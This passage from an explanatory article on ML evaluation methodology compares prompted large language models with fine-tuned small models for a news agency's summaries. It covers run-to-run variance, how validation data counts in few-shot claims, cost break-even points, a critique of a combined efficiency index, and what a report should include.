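Testing on more articles can't correct for an unlucky choice of examples in the prompt. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) found that the choice of examples was the most important random factor when models learn from a prompt, while the effect of example order depended on the dataset and model. Fine-tuned models vary with the training seed, which sets the order of the training data and any randomly initialised weights.

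Suppose the gap between the agency's two models shifts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from one draw of 50 examples to another. With 500 articles and R draws, the standard error is approximately

√(10² / 500 + 1.5² / R)

With one draw, the interval is about ±3.1 points, though the agency would calculate ±0.9 if it ignored this source of error. Testing that draw on 5,000 articles would narrow the interval only to ±3.0, while testing ten draws on the original 500 articles would narrow it to ±1.3.

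Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the same argument about prompts and judges. In two applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and judge were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included it. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the error variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Those shares could be very different for summaries, so Messing recommends a small pilot to find which factor to repeat.

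Sampling at a temperature above zero also adds variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this variation usually adds more error to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the difference between two models had to be about 11 percentage points to be significant. Pairing reduced this to 8, and averaging several answers per question as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Summaries may behave differently from code, which either passes or fails.

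Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated runs, unless users will run the model that way. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation within each question into fixed differences between questions, which averaging over runs can't remove. In one of Miller's worked examples, this tripled the smallest achievable variance.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how run-to-run variation affects the choice between small and large models. They repeated fine-tuning 100 times and most other methods 20 times. They first looked for the number of labelled examples at which a fine-tuned model overtakes a prompted one on average, then for the number at which the better model's average minus one standard deviation exceeds the other's average plus one standard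 deviation.

The headline figure is about 100 labels on average, or two to three times as many under the stricter rule. The figures for the best models vary much more. To overtake the best general-purpose model prompted without examples, a small fine-tuned model needed 30 labels for sorting questions by type and 4,250 for yes-or-no reading questions. For news topics, overtaking the best model prompted with examples took 300 labels on average and 800 under the stricter rule.

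*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026), a newer study of decision tasks, found a similar spread. A small open model needed 250 to 8,000 labels to match a commercial one, and on one dataset it fell short with every number of labels tested. Neither study covers summarisation. Pecher and colleagues recommend prompting for that task because they expect fine-tuning to need an extensive dataset.

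A reasonable plan for the agency would be ten draws of 50 examples and three wordings of the instruction. Both models should get the same draws. Mosbach and colleagues used the same numbers of draws and wordings in most of their tests, giving 30 runs for each method and sample size.

### Validation data in a few-shot claim

Before the test, researchers have to choose a prompt, a learning rate and when to stop training. They usually do this by trying several settings on validation data, which are labelled examples kept apart from the training and test data. Suppose the agency uses 500 validation pairs to pick the best of ten prompts, then puts 50 examples in the prompt and reports a "50-shot" result. That result depended on 550 labelled pairs, so in a fair comparison the fine-tuned model could train on all 550.

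In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish "tuned" few-shot learning, in which the experimenter uses extra data to make choices such as the prompt, from "true" few-shot learning, in which the experimenter makes every choice using only the few examples. They tested nine GPT models on completing facts such as a person's birthplace, with five examples and up to 16 candidate prompts for each type of fact. They chose a prompt without extra data by having the model predict each example from the other four.

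The prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompts, which could be identified only with held-out examples, and only slightly better than prompts picked at random. Using as many as 40 examples to choose the prompts did not clearly help. ADAPET, a fine-tuning method, also lost its lead over two older methods when Perez and colleagues chose its settings without extra data.

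Choosing between prompts is hard because most prompts worth considering will differ by less than the agency can measure. If it keeps 10 of its 50 pairs for validation, and the score differences between two prompts again have a standard deviation of 10, it can measure the gap between those prompts only to within about 6 points.

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they chose among versions of their fine-tuned models using a large evaluation set, which is unrealistic. They found that 50 random examples would have been enough to identify the versions that generalised well. Using 50 extra examples for selection is useful in the condition with 1,000 pairs, but it would double the number of labels in the 50-example condition.

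The agency could instead fix its settings in advance, perhaps using Bulgarian articles, and report that it did. Perez and colleagues class this as a third kind of few-shot learning, not directly comparable with the other two. Choosing a prompt by its score on the test articles is worse. If ten prompts are equally good and each average score has an independent error of 1 point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is.

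### Costs on both sides

A fine-tuned model has high one-off costs and a low cost per summary, while a prompted model is usually the reverse. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) calculates the price of one request to a commercial model as

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *SUMONE* (2026). If an article has 1,000 tokens, the instruction 100 and the summary 60, each summary costs $0.00029. Including fifty examples in the prompt adds 53,000 input tokens and raises the cost per summary to $0.0109.

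The cost estimate for the small model assumes a rented processor at $0.80 an hour, the rate that *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* used, and 10,000 summaries an hour. It also assumes that a day of staff time costs $500 and that any pair the agency has to buy costs $4, the price of the freelance writers' summaries. The computing for fine-tuning is cheap enough to ignore.

| Option | Staff time | Labels, if bought | Per 1,000 summaries |
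|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, instruction with length and style | $500 | $0 | $0.29 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 50 examples in the prompt | $500 | $200 | $10.89 |
| Small model, 1,000 pairs | $1,500 | $4,000 | $0.08 |

The small model becomes cheaper after

V = (difference in one-off costs) / (difference in cost per summary)

The agency already owns its pairs, so the small model becomes cheaper overall than the prompt with 50 examples after about 92,500 summaries, or two and a half years at 100 articles a day. It becomes cheaper than the plain instruction only after 4.7 million summaries, or about 129 years. If the agency had to buy the pairs, it would need 444,000 and 23.6 million summaries respectively. A company that owns its pairs and summarises a million documents a day would recover the extra cost within five days, even against the plain instruction.

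A specialised small model recovers its extra one-off costs after fewer documents when the documents are longer or the alternative model is more expensive. For extracting information from contracts, *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) reports $0.018 per document for a specialised small model on the user's own hardware and $0.149 to $0.456 for leading commercial models. At the smallest difference, the savings would cover $5,000 of extra one-off costs after about 38,000 contracts.

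A comparison should account for how much owned hardware will be used, because a machine costs the same when it stands idle. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of radiology reports, is unusually thorough in counting labels, training, hardware and power. It spreads the price of the hardware over 4,000 hours a year at 4,500 reports an hour, or 18 million reports a year. A hospital with far fewer reports and no other use for the machine would pay much more per report.

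Correcting summaries may cost more than producing them. If an editor earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes to fix a bad summary, each fix costs $1. A model that produces two more bad summaries per hundred than another then adds $20 in editing per 1,000 summaries, which is more than any price in the table. A small difference in quality should therefore matter more to the news agency than the price of computing.

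### A combined index

Some researchers combine quality and cost into one number. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, tested 16 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on five tasks and ranked them by a "Performance-Efficiency Ratio":

PER = (accuracy × throughput × memory × latency)^¼

Throughput is the amount of text processed per second on each processor, and latency is the time per token or per item. Each factor is first rescaled so that the worst of the 16 models gets 0 and the best gets 1. Models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had the highest ratios on every task, and Cao and colleagues recommend them where computing power is limited.

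The formula makes that result likely because three of its four factors measure efficiency, and two of those, latency and throughput, largely measure the same thing. For models on a single processor, latency is one divided by throughput (854 tokens a second is 1.17 milliseconds per token), so speed counts twice.

Multiplication also means that a model with the worst value on any factor scores zero. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has the highest accuracy, 0.80, but a ratio of 0 because it uses the most memory. The smallest Qwen2.5 has an accuracy of 0.30 but a ratio of 0.50. Cao and colleagues wanted to prevent strength on one factor from making up for a critical weakness on another, but here the smallest model's speed makes up for its low accuracy.

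The ratio also depends on which other models are in the test. If we remove the smallest Qwen2.5 from the SQuAD results, Gemma-2-2B's ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.92 with no change in its own performance. At least one published value also looks wrong. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has a published ratio of 0 on SQuAD, but it isn't the worst on any factor, and the formula gives about 0.30.

The memory figures appear to be per processor, which favours the large models. The 32-billion-parameter model is spread over several processors, so its figure on SQuAD is the same as that of a 4-billion-parameter model on one.

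Cao and colleagues did not fine-tune any model, include the cost of labels or test summarisation, so the agency can't base its choice on their ranking alone. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* covers summaries and uses weighted averages of rescaled scores, which avoid the zeros but let a low price offset poor summaries. The agency would do better to set a minimum quality, judged by its editors, and choose the cheapest option that meets it at its own volume.

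### What to report

Readers can interpret a gap between two models only if the report gives:

- the exact version and date of each model, and any known training on the dataset or similar ones;
- the condition behind every score, with the total number of labelled examples, including those used for validation;
- the full prompts, how many the researchers tried and how they chose among them, along with the temperature and any limit on length;
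- the scoring program and its settings, the average length of outputs and references, and the share of outputs that were empty, cut off or in the wrong language;
- the number of test documents, and the average paired difference with its 95% interval;
- the number of runs, what varied between them, and how far the results spread;
- the one-off costs, the cost per summary and the expected volume, if the report recommends a model.
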